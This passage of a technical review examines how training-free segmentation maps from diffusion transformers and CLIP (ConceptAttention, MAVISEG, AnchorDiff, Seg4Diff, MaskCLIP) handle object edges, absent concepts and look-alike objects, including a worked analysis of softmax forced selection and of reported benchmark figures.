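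Even for small objects, the grid and the cut-off explain only part of the shortfall in mIoU. A disc that covers a tenth of a 1024-pixel image has a radius of 183 pixels. By the formula in the previous section, a halo of 6.4 pixels lowers its IoU to 0.93. An mIoU of 71% must also reflect larger errors, such as holes, spill over several patches, and regions that the map gets wrong.

### How far the human outlines can be trusted

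Some of the disagreement may be the annotators' fault. In the earlier dog image, the annotators' outline includes the area between the ears and the body, while ConceptAttention's mask leaves it out. Helbling and colleagues take this as a sign that segmentation is ambiguous and human annotation has limits, and they say their maps are sometimes better than the ground truth.

It is unclear whether the mask or the annotation is wrong in this example. If background shows through between the ear and the body, the mask is right and the annotator drew a loose outline. But the paper calls the area "the part of the dog between the ears and it's body", which would mean the mask has a hole. Looking at the photo could settle this case, but a handful of examples can't show how often the annotation is at fault.

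To find out how much of the missing 29 points is the map's error, one could have several people outline the same objects and measure the IoU between their outlines. If a method agrees with one annotator as well as a second annotator does, any further improvement can't be measured. The ConceptAttention paper reports no such comparison, so this remains unclear. Ambiguous outlines are also a weak explanation for the gap between methods, because ConceptAttention and cross-attention were scored against the same outlines.

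### Repairing the read-out

MAVISEG is meant to fix hollow interiors and spill across edges without changing FLUX or how ConceptAttention computes its scores. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that ConceptAttention discards useful information because it takes its scores at a single noise level, compares patches only with a word, and labels each patch without regard to similar patches elsewhere in the image.

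Their first change is to average the scores over several noise levels. They report that the early, noisy steps contain the coarse layout and the later steps contain the detail inside objects, so no single step has both.

The second change adds a visual prototype of each concept. They run the original method on a pool of unlabelled images, collect the patches that score highest for "horse", and average their vectors. Each patch then gets two scores, one for its similarity to the word and one for its similarity to the prototype. This is meant for cases where the map puts a horse in the right place but scores it as a cow, so it addresses labels more than edges. No person checks the patches the original method picks, so any wrong ones become part of the prototype.

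The third change deals with holes and edges directly, by passing scores between patches with similar vectors:

F_new = αPF + (1 − α)S

S holds the scores after the first two changes, F starts equal to S, and P is a table of links between patches. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how much comes from the linked patches in each round. This resembles the repeated self-attention repair that made the "sheep" map spread beyond the sheep, but it has two safeguards. Each patch links only to its most similar patches, which removes the many small weights that Sun and colleagues blamed for the spreading. Each round also mixes S back in, so the map settles at a fixed result.

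In the four-patch example from the previous section, the scores began at 0.8 for the cat's back, 0.2 for the hole on its belly, 0.5 for the halo on the nearby grass and 0.1 for the grass further away. If the two cat patches are linked only to each other, the two grass patches are too, and α is 0.9, the scores settle at 0.52 and 0.48 for the cat and 0.31 and 0.29 for the grass. The belly now scores higher than the halo. MAVISEG then blends in some of the earlier scores again, which limits the damage if the links are wrong but also brings back a little of the hole and the halo.

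For the repair, Chakraborty and colleagues link patches by the similarity of their vectors rather than by their distance in the image, because ordinary spatial smoothing blurs boundaries. This helps only where the vectors on the two sides of a boundary differ. If the vector of a grass patch at the edge of a cat already contains a lot of information about the cat, its most similar patches may include cat patches, and the cat's score will spread to it.

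MAVISEG raises ConceptAttention's mIoU by an average of 4.0 points over six benchmarks, with the largest gains where the original maps were weakest. The figure combines filled holes, corrected labels and tighter edges, so it doesn't measure edge improvement alone. MAVISEG also predicts on the same patch grid and enlarges the predictions afterwards, so the 16-pixel limit remains.

### Maps for video

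The ICML version of ConceptAttention also covers video generation. *Interpretable Motion-Attentive Maps* (Jun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents GramCol, a method that makes a separate map for each frame of a video for any text concept, including words for motion. A second step selects the features that respond to motion, so the final map shows when and where something moves. Like ConceptAttention, the method needs no training.

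Jun and colleagues report strong results on locating motion and on segmenting video without training, and they call their maps clearer. Their main claims concern finding the right region at the right time, which a map can do even if it blurs the edges of every object. GramCol extends concept maps to verbs and to time, but the reported results don't establish whether its maps follow object outlines more closely than earlier ones.

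## ConceptAttention when the queried concept is not in the image

ConceptAttention scores a patch for one concept relative to the other concepts on the user's list. A patch can therefore score high for "dog" just because "grass" and "sky" match it even worse. When the photo shows no dog, these background concepts are often the only ones "dog" is compared with.

### The softmax on one patch of cat fur

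Take a photo of a cat on grass and the queries "dog", "grass" and "sky". Suppose a patch of the cat's fur has raw scores, the dot products before softmax, of 4 for "dog", 1 for "grass" and 0 for "sky". Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. "Dog" therefore receives 54.6 / 58.3, or 0.94. If the user adds "cat", with a raw score of 7, the shares change completely:

| Query | Raw score | Share without "cat" | Share with "cat" |
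|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 4 | 0.936 | 0.047 |
| "grass" | 1 | 0.047 | 0.002 |
| "sky" | 0 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| "cat" | 7 | – | 0.950 |

The share for "dog" falls to 0.05, although the patch matches "dog" as well as it did before. (In the real method the raw scores could change too, because the concepts attend to each other.)

Now subtract 10 from every score. The factor exp(−10) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels:

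exp(xᵢ − 10) / Σ exp(xⱼ − 10) = exp(xᵢ) / Σ exp(xⱼ)

Softmax gives "dog" the same 0.94 for scores of −6, −9 and −10 as for scores of 4, 1 and 0, so the resulting map doesn't show how good the best match was. ConceptAttention applies softmax in each layer and then averages the layers' maps, which doesn't restore that information.

The formula doesn't guarantee that "dog" wins anything. On a photo of an empty lawn, "grass" could win every patch and leave "dog" near zero everywhere. What the formula does guarantee is that every patch goes to some concept on the list. With s for the raw scores and the sum running over all the other queries b, the share for "dog" is

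1 / (1 + Σ exp(s_b − s_dog))

An absent concept gets a large share wherever it is clearly the best match among the queries for something in the image. For example, if the queries are "dog", "grass" and "sky", "dog" probably gets a large share where there is a cat.

### Other steps that always select something

ConceptAttention's single-object masks contain every patch that scores above the map's mean. Unless all patches have the same score, at least one must score above the mean, so the mask is not empty.

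This matters even when the list includes the right answer. Suppose the cat covers 10% of the photo and grass covers the rest, and each grass patch scores 5 for "grass", 1 for "sky" and 0 for both animals. The "dog" map then looks like this:

| Query list | Score on the cat | Score on the grass | Mean | Mask for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog", "grass", "sky" | 0.936 | 0.007 | 0.100 | the whole cat |
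| "dog", "grass", "sky", "cat" | 0.047 | 0.007 | 0.011 | the whole cat |

Adding "cat" to the concept list lowers the "dog" score on the cat by a factor of 20 but leaves the "dog" mask unchanged. With "cat" in the list, labeling each patch with its highest-scoring concept would correctly assign the cat to "cat", and a fixed cut-off of 0.5 would give an empty "dog" mask. Without "cat" in the list, the same cut-off would not give an empty mask.

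Rescaling each "dog" map to run from 0 to 1 gives both a maximum of 1, so the map that peaked at 0.047 looks as bright as the one that peaked at 0.936.

Helbling and colleagues write their formula for cross-attention maps with a softmax across patches, so each word's weights sum to one whether or not the image shows the concept. If the image shows a cat on a lawn, the map for "dog" has a clear peak. A word that matched nothing in the image could get a flat map, which would hint that the concept is absent.

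ConceptAttention also applies a softmax of this kind before it draws any map. The "dog" token's attention weights over all patches and concepts sum to one. If much of that weight goes to the cat, the output vector for "dog" contains some of the cat's content, which could raise its match with the cat's patches. The maps rely on the same process for concepts that are present, since scores drop sharply when the concepts can't attend to the image. No one seems to have measured its effect on absent concepts.

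### Why the published tests could not reveal the problem

In their single-object tests, Helbling and colleagues query only the known class and fixed background concepts such as "background", "grass" and "sky". They never query "dog" on a cat photo, for example, so a false "dog" mask can't lower the score. They also shorten "Maltese dog" to "dog", which removes some of the closest wrong answers, such as another breed.

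The description of the multi-class test doesn't specify whether the list contained all 20 VOC classes or only those in the photo. The test could assign patches to absent classes only if the list contained all 20.

*Seg4Diff* (2025) introduced another way to read maps from diffusion transformers, using the attention from image patches to the words of the prompt. In its test, the prompt for each image contains only the names of the classes that annotators marked there, for example "car mountain sky water". The car's pixels therefore can't be labeled as an absent class such as "boat". The paper notes that the CLIP-based methods in its comparison process the full list of class names, so they are tested under different conditions.

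### What happens without background concepts

In *AnchorDiff*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested how much ConceptAttention depends on background concepts. They ran it on ImageNet-Segmentation with two versions of Stable Diffusion 3, always querying a class that was in the image. All figures are percentages.

| ConceptAttention setting | SD3.5 mIoU | SD3.5 accuracy | SD3 mIoU | SD3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
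| Single concept | 55.24 | 71.24 | 54.71 | 70.72 |
| Without softmax | 58.68 | 73.96 | 58.87 | 74.11 |
| With background concepts | 72.04 | 83.75 | 68.75 | 81.48 |

Background concepts add 17 points of mIoU on SD3.5 and 14 on SD3, but it isn't clear what the "single" setting computes. A softmax over one concept would give every patch the same score. The mask would then be either empty or full, depending on whether it includes patches exactly at the mean, and this would be the same for both models. Their "single" scores would therefore be identical, but they differ by about half a point.

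The setting must therefore involve something other than a softmax over one concept, and the paper doesn't explain what. It could be a softmax across patches, which would keep each layer's ranking of the patches but change the mean, and so the mask. The setting without softmax is easier to interpret because it presumably thresholds the raw scores. Background concepts still add 13 points over that setting on SD3.5.

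The mIoU figures add little to the accuracy figures. In five of the six cases, mIoU equals a / (2 − a), where a is the accuracy. For example, an accuracy of 0.8375 gives an mIoU of 0.8375 / 1.1625 = 0.7204. In the sixth case, the single concept on SD3.5, mIoU is about 0.1 points lower than the formula gives. The original ConceptAttention figures for this dataset also fit the formula. This relation results from adding up the overlaps and the unions of object and background before dividing, instead of averaging two separate IoUs. If the papers calculated mIoU this way, the relation holds for objects of any size and can't be used to estimate how large they are, and mIoU can be as misleading as accuracy when images are mostly background.

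AnchorDiff's score hardly changes when background concepts are added, rising from 77.29% to 77.54% on SD3.5. Both figures are too high for the formula, which would give 74.6% for AnchorDiff's single-concept accuracy of 85.46%. Zhang and Zhang may have averaged the two methods' results differently, so it is safer to compare the methods by accuracy.

Background concepts help so much because softmax compares the scores of different words within each patch. Some patches may have high dot products with every word, for instance because their vectors are long. Suppose a grass patch scores 6 for "cat" and 9 for "grass", while a fur patch scores 5 for "cat" and 1 for "grass". The grass patch has the higher raw score for "cat". But softmax over both words depends only on the "cat" score minus the "grass" score, which is −3 for the grass patch and 4 for the fur patch, so it gives "cat" 0.05 on the grass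 and 0.98 on the fur.

The comparison that removes this error also discards the absolute strength of the match. Removing the error helps when the queried concept is present, but without the absolute strength, an absent concept can get a confident region. The ablation measures only the benefit because the queried class was in every image.

### Adding a "background" query

If "background" is added as a query in the first example, the fur patch's share for "dog" depends on its score for "background". The share is 0.83 if that score is 2, 0.48 if it is 4, and 0.12 if it is 6. Adding "background" can therefore prevent a patch from being assigned to "dog" when it matches "background" better, which should be true of most patches of lawn, wall or sky.

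The "background" concept is much less likely to prevent ConceptAttention from labeling the cat "dog". In ordinary captions, "background" describes the scenery behind the main subject, and ConceptAttention doesn't train the model to read it as "anything not on this list". A cat in the foreground may therefore match "dog" better than it matches "background".

Adding more background words may mostly cover the same areas again. Chakraborty and colleagues compared the visual prototypes that MAVISEG builds for each word and found that "wall" and "background" were the closest pair, with a cosine similarity of 0.96 to 0.99 (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). They consider this harmless for segmentation, since both words stand for background. But a second such word would add little when the goal is to reject an absent animal.

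A general word for foreground objects might work better. *MMDiff* (2026) uses ConceptAttention's concept tokens with words such as "object" and "background" to guide other predictions. If the list included "object" or "animal" as well as "dog", the cat could match the general word instead. But a real dog might also match "animal" better than "dog", and the fix would then reject a concept that is present.

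### Using a longer list

If each patch takes its best label, adding "cat" to the list fixes the problem for cats, but a fox will still be labeled "dog" or "cat" unless "fox" is on the list too. A user who doesn't know what is in the image can't be sure that the list contains the right label, and each added word is another label that can be assigned to a patch by mistake.

A long list can still help when none of its words fits. Suppose it contains n irrelevant words that all score b on a patch where "dog" scores s. The share for "dog" is then

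1 / (1 + n · exp(b − s))

With 150 irrelevant words scoring 1, a cat patch that scores 4 for "dog" gets a share of 0.12, while a real dog patch scoring 7 gets 0.73. A fixed cut-off of 0.5 would accept the dog patch and reject the cat patch. This cut-off requires the raw score s to exceed b + ln n, which is about 6 here. Because the formula uses only the difference between s and b, it still works if all scores in an image shift up or down together.

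This depends on the irrelevant words having similar scores from image to image, which may not be true. It also requires a fixed cut-off. The highest-score rule would still label the cat patch "dog", which scores 4, no matter how many other words score 1.

It is unclear how much absent classes on the list lower segmentation scores in practice. FA-Seg scored 14 points lower on PASCAL Context when it had to predict the list, but part of that drop presumably came from present classes that the prediction left out.

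### Setting a threshold on the raw scores

The raw scores retain the absolute level that softmax discards. If dogs always scored above 6 for "dog" and everything else scored below 5, a threshold between the two would reject the query whenever the image had no dog, regardless of which other concepts were listed. A pipeline could use this threshold to decide whether to show a map, then use softmax to draw it.

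It is hard to find a threshold that works for more than one image because, as Chakraborty and colleagues report, raw dot products in diffusion transformers vary across images. A cat might score 4 for "dog" in one photo, while a real dog scores only 3.5 in another because all scores there are lower. Any threshold low enough to detect the dog would also accept the cat. Different words may need different thresholds as well.

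MAVISEG deals with the variation by normalizing each image's scores:

g(S) = (S − mean of S) / (median gap between a patch's best and second-best concept)

This normalization puts the scores for text and for visual prototypes on a common scale without changing which concept scores highest in each patch. However, it can't be used to detect absence, because it removes the information a presence test would need along with the variation between images. If every score in an image drops by 10, so does the mean, and g(S) stays the same.

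Choosing a threshold by hand is what a trained presence score, like the one in SAM 3, is meant to avoid.

### Comparing the same query across images

Another option is to run "dog" on many photos known to contain no dogs and record the highest raw score in each. Suppose 99% of these photos stay below 5. A highest score of 4 in a new photo then gives no reason to believe it contains a dog, while a score of 7 would be unusual for a photo without one. Using the same word every time removes differences between words, but scores still vary between images. This variation widens the range of scores for dog-free photos and makes a real dog harder to detect.

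The comparison can reliably reject a cat only if the reference photos include cats and other animals that resemble dogs. If the photos show mostly cars and buildings, a cat could have an unusually high score for "dog" and pass the test. Even with suitable reference photos, a dog that is small or partly hidden may score no higher than a clearly visible cat.

MAVISEG runs the same queries on many images to build its prototypes, but it doesn't compare the results to decide which images to use. For each concept, it takes the best-matching 2% of patches from each of 300 unlabelled images, about 82 per image. If 15 of those images contained a horse, 95% of the patches in the "horse" prototype would come from images without one. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that the scorer "cannot skip images in which a concept does not appear".

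When they increased the share of patches from 0.5% to 20%, the average cosine similarity between prototypes of different concepts rose from 0.59 to 0.75. They attribute this to surplus patches that belong to other things and pull all the prototypes in a common direction. The effect on the final masks was small. mIoU on VOC fell from 57.4% at the 2% they chose to 56.3% at 20%.

In a second experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues built the prototypes for the VOC classes from ADE20K images, where some of those classes are rare or missing. These prototypes gave 59% of the mIoU gain that prototypes built from VOC images had given. A concept with no example in the pool "still receives a prototype", made from patches of something else. This is forced selection across a whole collection of images. The researchers infer it from how the method works and didn't count how many patches came from the wrong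 objects.

### What a direct test would have to measure

No published study seems to have queried a diffusion transformer for concepts known to be absent and counted the false regions. The claim that ConceptAttention highlights a cat when queried for "dog" therefore rests on the formula and on related evidence. The proof about the mean cut-off needs no experiment. Nobody has published the raw scores for absent concepts, which would show how often such a concept outscores background concepts on a patch, and by how much.

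*Seg4Diff* provides related evidence from padding tokens, which fill unused positions in the text input and have no meaning of their own. When the text input was all padding, the attention maps of single tokens still covered coherent regions, with different tokens covering different objects or parts. With the best-matching map chosen for each region, they reached an mIoU of 44.9% on ADE20K, compared with 42.4% for DiffCut, a method designed to find regions without labels. On VOC, DiffCut scored 7 points higher. A token's map can therefore show a clean, object-shaped region even when the token doesn't name the object.

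This evidence is less direct than a test of "dog" on a cat photo. Padding tokens are part of the model's normal input, and image patches attend to them but not to the concepts that ConceptAttention adds. Other kinds of model provide more direct evidence: Stable Diffusion's U-Net can produce active maps for absent concepts, and CLIP segmentation can assign pixels to absent classes.

A direct test could query "dog" on photos of cats without dogs, first with the usual background concepts and then with "cat" added to the list. It would need a measure other than IoU. When the true mask is empty, any false mask has an IoU of 0, whether it covers one pixel or the whole image, and a correct empty mask gives 0 divided by 0. Average precision is also undefined, because there are no object pixels to rank. More useful measures would be the share of the image that the false mask covers, and how often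 the highest raw score for "dog" on a cat photo exceeds the highest one on a dog photo.

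## AnchorDiff: separating objects that look alike

If a photo shows a lion lying next to a tiger, the attention map for "lion" often shades both animals. Zhang and Zhang call this concept leakage, where shading for one queried object falls on another that looks like it. They developed AnchorDiff to reduce concept leakage in Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 without any training.

In ConceptAttention, "lion" and "tiger" compete for every patch if the user lists both, but according to Zhang and Zhang, when two objects look alike, each one's map still highlights parts of the other.

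### Measuring leakage

To measure the problem, Zhang and Zhang use the Non-target Activation Ratio (NAR). It is the share of a map's total score on the marked objects that falls on the wrong ones:

NAR = Σ H(p) over the other objects / Σ H(p) over all marked objects

H(p) is the map's score for the queried concept at pixel p. If a lion and a tiger each cover 100 pixels, and the "lion" map scores 0.8 at each lion pixel and 0.2 at each tiger pixel, the NAR is 20 / (80 + 20), or 20%.

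If a method ignored the word and drew the same map for "lion" and "tiger", the two ratios would add up to 1, however the score was split between the animals. With k objects, the ratios would add up to k − 1. The test described below has 1,272 images and 2,842 image-concept pairs, so such a method would average (2,842 − 1,272) / 2,842, or 55.2%. A method with an NAR near 55% therefore hardly distinguishes the objects.

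The ratio also depends on where a map's scores start. Subtracting 0.1 from both scores in the example lowers the NAR from 20% to 12.5%. AnchorDiff's maps always start at 0 because of min-max rescaling, but Zhang and Zhang don't say whether they rescaled the other methods' maps before computing the ratio.

Zhang and Zhang built their own test, the Multi-Concept Confusion Dataset. Each image contains two or three similar things, such as a lion, a tiger and a leopard, or an apple, a tomato and an orange. Some images come from the web and others from the image generators FLUX and Seedream. The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL located each object, and the segmentation model SAM 2 outlined it. Zhang and Zhang then inspected the masks by hand but don't report how many they rejected or corrected.

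For this dataset, AnchorDiff defines mIoU and mAP over object pixels only. A "lion" mask that extends 16 pixels into the grass therefore doesn't lower the score, but it does if the animals are touching and the mask extends onto the tiger.

### How much each method leaks

The table shows the results in percent. All methods except DAAM ran on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

| Method | mIoU | mAP | NAR |
|---|---|---|---|
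| DAAM (SDXL) | 24.46 | 64.12 | 50.66 |
| Cross-attention | 28.37 | 88.06 | 28.45 |
| ConceptAttention | 39.97 | 88.73 | 26.36 |
| Seg4Diff | 46.57 | 84.22 | 19.08 |
| AnchorDiff | 68.85 | 89.38 | 12.21 |

DAAM's NAR is only a little better than that of a map that doesn't depend on the word. AnchorDiff's NAR is less than half of ConceptAttention's, and its mIoU is 29 points higher. Its mAP is less than a point higher, so it is only slightly better at ranking the right object's pixels above the others. Most of the mIoU gain must come from the shape of the map and where the cut-off falls.

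The comparison may be unfair to ConceptAttention. The paper doesn't specify whether the concept list for "lion" also contained "tiger". If the list contained only "lion" and some background words, the tiger's patches had no better label, and part of the measured leakage was forced selection.

Seg4Diff leaks less than ConceptAttention. It uses the attention from image patches to words in a single layer, which in Stable Diffusion 3 is layer 9, where the text tokens' value vectors are unusually large relative to the image tokens'. *Seg4Diff* also reports that blurring the patches' attention to the text in this layer makes the generated image stop matching its prompt, which suggests that the model uses the layer to place what the words describe in the image. Each patch's attention adds up to a fixed total, so a tiger patch that attends strongly to "tiger" has less left for "lion". That could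 explain the lower NAR if Zhang and Zhang put both names in the prompt, but they don't test this.

### How a good ranking can produce a bad mask

Cross-attention has an mAP of 88% and an mIoU of 28% on the same images, which is possible because only mIoU depends on the cut-off.

An image of 100 patches might contain ten lion patches, ten tiger patches and 80 background patches. For the query "lion", two lion patches score 1.0 and the other eight score 0.04, while the tiger patches score 0.02 and the background patches 0.03. Every lion patch scores higher than every tiger patch, so average precision on the objects is 1. But the two scores of 1.0 raise the mean to 0.049, and with the mean as the cut-off, only those two patches pass. The mask covers a fifth of the lion, for an IoU of 0.2.

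A cut-off that is too low would reduce the score less on this test. A mask that covered all the objects in every image would average an mIoU of 1,272 / 2,842, or 44.8%. Cross-attention scores well below that, so if only object pixels count, many of its masks must miss much of the queried object. *Seg4Diff* describes the same fault in maps of attention from words to patches, which tend to show only parts of an object, but it bases this on example pictures, not measurements.

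In a controlled test, Chakraborty and colleagues found that giving MAVISEG's visual prototypes more weight improved ranking but worsened the masks. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 2 increased mAP on VOC from 77.7% to 79.1% and lowered mIoU from 57.4% to 55.8%.

### Why look-alikes get similar scores

Zhang and Zhang measured how similar the model's internal vectors are for different pairs of patches. They compared output vectors, and separately compared rows of the self-attention table, each of which lists how strongly one patch attends to every other patch. The figures are average cosine similarities in percent:

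| What they compared | Same object | Look-alike objects | Object and background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output vectors | 79.40 | 67.27 | 41.80 |
| Rows of self-attention | 21.83 | 4.65 | 1.13 |

The output vectors of a lion patch and a tiger patch are almost as similar as those of two lion patches. To see how this affects a concept map, take patches i and j whose vectors have length 1 and cosine similarity ρ. Their scores s for any word are related by

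s_j = ρ s_i + r

where r comes from the part of patch j's vector that is perpendicular to patch i's. Suppose one lion patch scores 10 for "lion". The first term gives another lion patch 7.9, a tiger patch 6.7 and a background patch 4.2. The remainder r can raise or lower each of these, but it has to create nearly all of the difference between lion and tiger. If it doesn't, the shading spills onto the tiger.

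The 42% similarity between object and background helps explain the halo in the same way, since grass starts with a substantial part of the lion's score. But that figure is an average that includes background far from any object, and the table doesn't list nearby patches separately. Patches right beside the lion are probably more similar to it than the average, because their output vectors mix in content from the patches they attend to.

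Self-attention rows distinguish objects far better. The rows of two patches from the same object are almost five times as similar as the rows of patches from two look-alike objects, and 19 times as similar as the rows of an object patch and a background patch. A lion patch and a tiger patch may contain similar fur, but each mostly attends to its own animal and surroundings.

The individual attention weights are less useful for connecting a whole object. They average 0.0218 between neighbouring patches and 0.000086, about 250 times less, between patches more than 16 cells apart. The lion's head and tail therefore hardly attend to each other, but their attention rows can still be similar if both attend to the patches in between.

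### Starting from one patch

AnchorDiff uses the word only to choose a starting point. It adds concept tokens as ConceptAttention does, averages their attention to the image patches over all layers, and keeps the patch with the highest weight, called the anchor. The rest of the word's map, including any shading on the tiger, has no further effect.

The outline comes from a graph that links similar patches. AnchorDiff gates the links by comparing the self-attention rows of every pair of patches and keeping the most similar 2% of pairs, about 82 links per patch on the 64 by 64 grid. Each link's weight equals the similarity of the two patches' output vectors, and all other pairs get zero.

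With the gate, the average link weight is 10.14% within an object, 0.04% between look-alikes and 0.03% between object and background. Comparison with the ungated figures suggests that the gate keeps about one in eight links within an object, but fewer than one in a thousand of the others.

The anchor starts with a score of 1 and every other patch with 0. In each of 160 rounds, every patch divides its score among the patches it links to, in proportion to the weights:

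s_new = Ŵᵀ s

Ŵ is the table of link weights with each row scaled to sum to one, so the total score stays at 1. In an invented example, let the lion's head link to its body and the body to its tail, each with a weight of 0.8, and let every patch link to itself with a weight of 1. The gate has removed the links to the tiger. If the anchor is on the head, the scores develop like this:

| Patch | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | After many rounds |
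|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion's head | 1 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Lion's body | 0 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Lion's tail | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Tiger | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Starting from the tail would lead to the same final scores. AnchorDiff then applies min-max rescaling and uses the mean as the cut-off.

The repeated self-attention repair for Stable Diffusion also passes scores between patches, but it starts from the word's whole map, including its errors. AnchorDiff starts from one patch and cuts most of the wrong links. The score still spreads through the weak ones that remain, so beyond about 160 rounds the NAR keeps rising and mIoU slowly falls.

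Without the gate, every patch links to almost every other, and the score quickly spreads over the whole image. The final map then barely depends on the anchor, so it is nearly the same for every word. NAR rises to 55.05% on Stable Diffusion 3.5, close to the 55.2% expected of a map that doesn't depend on the word. Keeping the gate but removing the output vectors lowers mIoU by only 1.2 points and leaves NAR unchanged. The separation between objects therefore comes mostly from the rows of self-attention.

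This ablation also casts doubt on the other two measures. Zhang and Zhang report an mAP of 14.42% without the gate, but if they had scored only object pixels, mAP could not fall below about 27%, even if every map ranked all the wrong objects' pixels first. They must have calculated mAP differently from how they describe it, perhaps by including background pixels. In that case, halos would also affect the reported mAP, and possibly the mIoU. The NAR without the gate fits its definition closely, so it is the better evidence that AnchorDiff reduces leakage.

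### When the starting patch is wrong

On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the anchor fell inside the queried object in 2,565 of 2,842 cases, or 90.25%. On Stable Diffusion 3, the rate was 89.09%. If the query is "lion" and the anchor lands on a tiger, the mask would cover the tiger and the NAR would be close to 100%. If all the wrong anchors fell on look-alikes, they could account for almost 10 of AnchorDiff's 12.21 points. The paper doesn't report how many fell on look-alikes and how many on the background.

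Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that AnchorDiff inherits any error in the anchor and that a single anchor may not cover several objects of the same kind. If two lions stand far apart, the score may never reach the second one, because the gate that separates the lions from the tiger can also cut the links between the lions. Zhang and Zhang suggest using several anchors, which would require a way to decide how many objects there are.

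Chakraborty and colleagues draw a related distinction for MAVISEG between errors in an object's extent and errors in its identity. Passing scores between patches can correct the extent, but not the identity if the starting scores are higher for the wrong object.

The choice of layers may also inflate AnchorDiff's results. Zhang and Zhang compared layers on the same dataset they used for the final test, and the 68.85% comes from layers 23 and 31, the best of the 28 pairs they tried on Stable Diffusion 3.5. (Their description of the setup names layers 10 and 23, which scored 67.25%.) Still, 27 of the 28 pairs had a higher mIoU than Seg4Diff and all 28 had a lower NAR, so the advantage doesn't depend on picking the best pair. The pair with the lowest NAR, 9.33%, reached an mIoU of only 58.66%, because a mask that avoids the tiger can still miss much of the lion.

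AnchorDiff's lead is smaller on photos with a single kind of object. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, its accuracy is 1.7 points higher than ConceptAttention's on ImageNet-Segmentation and 3.4 points higher on single-class VOC photos.

### A clean outline around the wrong thing

Zhang and Zhang queried only concepts that were in the image. The formulas in their method also have a clear implication for absent concepts, but this inference has not been tested.

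Some patch always has the highest weight for "dog", even when the photo contains no dog. AnchorDiff sets that patch's score to 1 however poor the match is. If the best match is a patch on a cat, the score spreads over the cat, and the gate stops it from spreading to the grass. The result would be a clean-edged mask of the cat, labelled "dog".

If "dog" and "cat" have the same anchor, their masks are identical, because the graph depends on the image and the prompt but not on the queried concept. Even if the anchors were at different points on the same cat, the masks would probably be almost the same after 160 rounds. A user could notice the conflict by comparing the two masks, but only if they queried both words.

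A blurred map that covers half a cat and some of the lawn looks doubtful. AnchorDiff would remove that warning sign along with the blur. A sharper outline is evidence only that the method has found the edges of some object, which may not match the queried word. The anchor's attention weight doesn't show whether the object matches either, because softmax makes the weight relative to the other patches.

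Other models have produced accurate masks for the wrong words. In *From Pixels to Concepts*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited 2,146 images so that an object stayed in place but its appearance, material or surroundings suggested something else. In one example, they put a teddy bear in a snowy scene and queried "polar bear". SAM 3, a model trained to segment objects from text prompts, outlined the teddy bear with high confidence. The models they tested often produced accurate masks for such misleading prompts. However, they chose the prompts to mislead, and they tested trained segmenters rather than concept maps read from a generator.

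*Counterfactual Segmentation Reasoning* (Li, Juvekar and colleagues, 2025) replaces an object with a similar one, for example a blue bus with a yellow taxi, and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. A model asked for the bus should then return nothing. The paper argues that a coherent mask on the wrong object is harder to detect than a wrong label, because checking it requires knowing what every pixel shows. Its 3,673 image pairs would also suit a test of AnchorDiff that queries "bus" before and after the swap and counts how often the second mask follows the outline of the taxi.

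## CLIP segmentation: absent classes that win pixels, present classes that win none

CLIP's training compares only whole images with whole captions, but researchers later found a way to match its internal vectors to words patch by patch. Tests of the resulting maps usually query a long list of classes, most of them absent from the picture, so they show what happens to absent concepts more directly than the tests of ConceptAttention do.

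### What CLIP's training leaves open

CLIP turns an image into one vector I and a caption into one vector T. In training it receives a batch of images with their captions, and the loss for each image is

loss = −log( exp(I·T⁺/τ) / Σ exp(I·T/τ) )

T⁺ is the image's own caption, the sum runs over all captions in the batch, and τ sets how much small differences in similarity count. A mirrored loss compares each caption with all the images in the batch. Both losses use a softmax, so adding the same amount to every similarity in the batch changes neither. The right caption is always in the batch, so CLIP is never trained to reject every caption. This training sets no similarity threshold above which a caption counts as true, which a "none of these" option would need.

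The standard way to get a map out of CLIP comes from Zhou, Loy and Dai (2021), in *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP*, who called their method MaskCLIP. In one version of CLIP, the last layer produces the image vector by attention pooling, a weighted average over all positions in the image:

I = Σ aᵢ F(vᵢ)

Here vᵢ is the value vector at position i, F is a learned transformation, and the weights aᵢ come from queries and keys. MaskCLIP discards the queries and keys, keeps F(vᵢ) for every position, and labels each patch with the class name whose text vector is most similar to its F(vᵢ). With small changes, the method also works on the transformer versions of CLIP.

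The same formula suggests why the edges are poor. Apart from a rescaling of the vectors, the match between image and caption is

I·T = Σ aᵢ (F(vᵢ)·T)

The loss depends only on the average of the patches' match scores. Suppose an image has two patches of cat and two of grass, all with equal weight. If each cat patch scores 0.4 for "cat" and each grass patch scores 0, the average is 0.2. The average is also 0.2 if each cat patch scores 0.3 and each grass patch scores 0.1. The loss for this caption is therefore the same, even though the second map gives the grass a positive score for "cat".

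MaskCLIP uses value vectors, which gave ConceptAttention its worst maps, but training treats these vectors differently in the two models. CLIP averages its last value vectors to make the image vector, so training matches them to text, though only as an average. The loss doesn't use the last attention layer's output at individual patches. *Training-Free Class Purification for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists an mIoU of 18.8% for unmodified CLIP and 43.4% for MaskCLIP on PASCAL VOC, with the background counted as a class.

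The grid is also coarse. In *CLIP-DINOiser*, Wysoczańska, Siméoni and colleagues (2023) use 16-pixel patches on images resized to 448 pixels along the shorter side, which gives 28 patches along that side, compared with FLUX's 64. They also found that CLIP produces similar features for "train" and "train tracks", and for "boat" and "sea", probably because they often appear together. A mask for "boat" can therefore spread over the water even with a finer grid.

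Their method, also called CLIP-DINOiser, replaces each patch's vector with an average over similar patches, as the self-attention repairs do for Stable Diffusion's maps. The researchers first took the similarities from the vision model DINO, which raised MaskCLIP's mIoU on VOC from 32.9% to 53.7%. (MaskCLIP scores lower here than in the comparison by Chen and colleagues, who used a different set-up.) They then trained one small layer on 1,000 unlabelled images to predict DINO's similarities from CLIP's own vectors, and the score with these predicted similarities was 54.0%. CLIP's vectors therefore contain a good deal of information about the layout of objects that matching them directly with words does not use.

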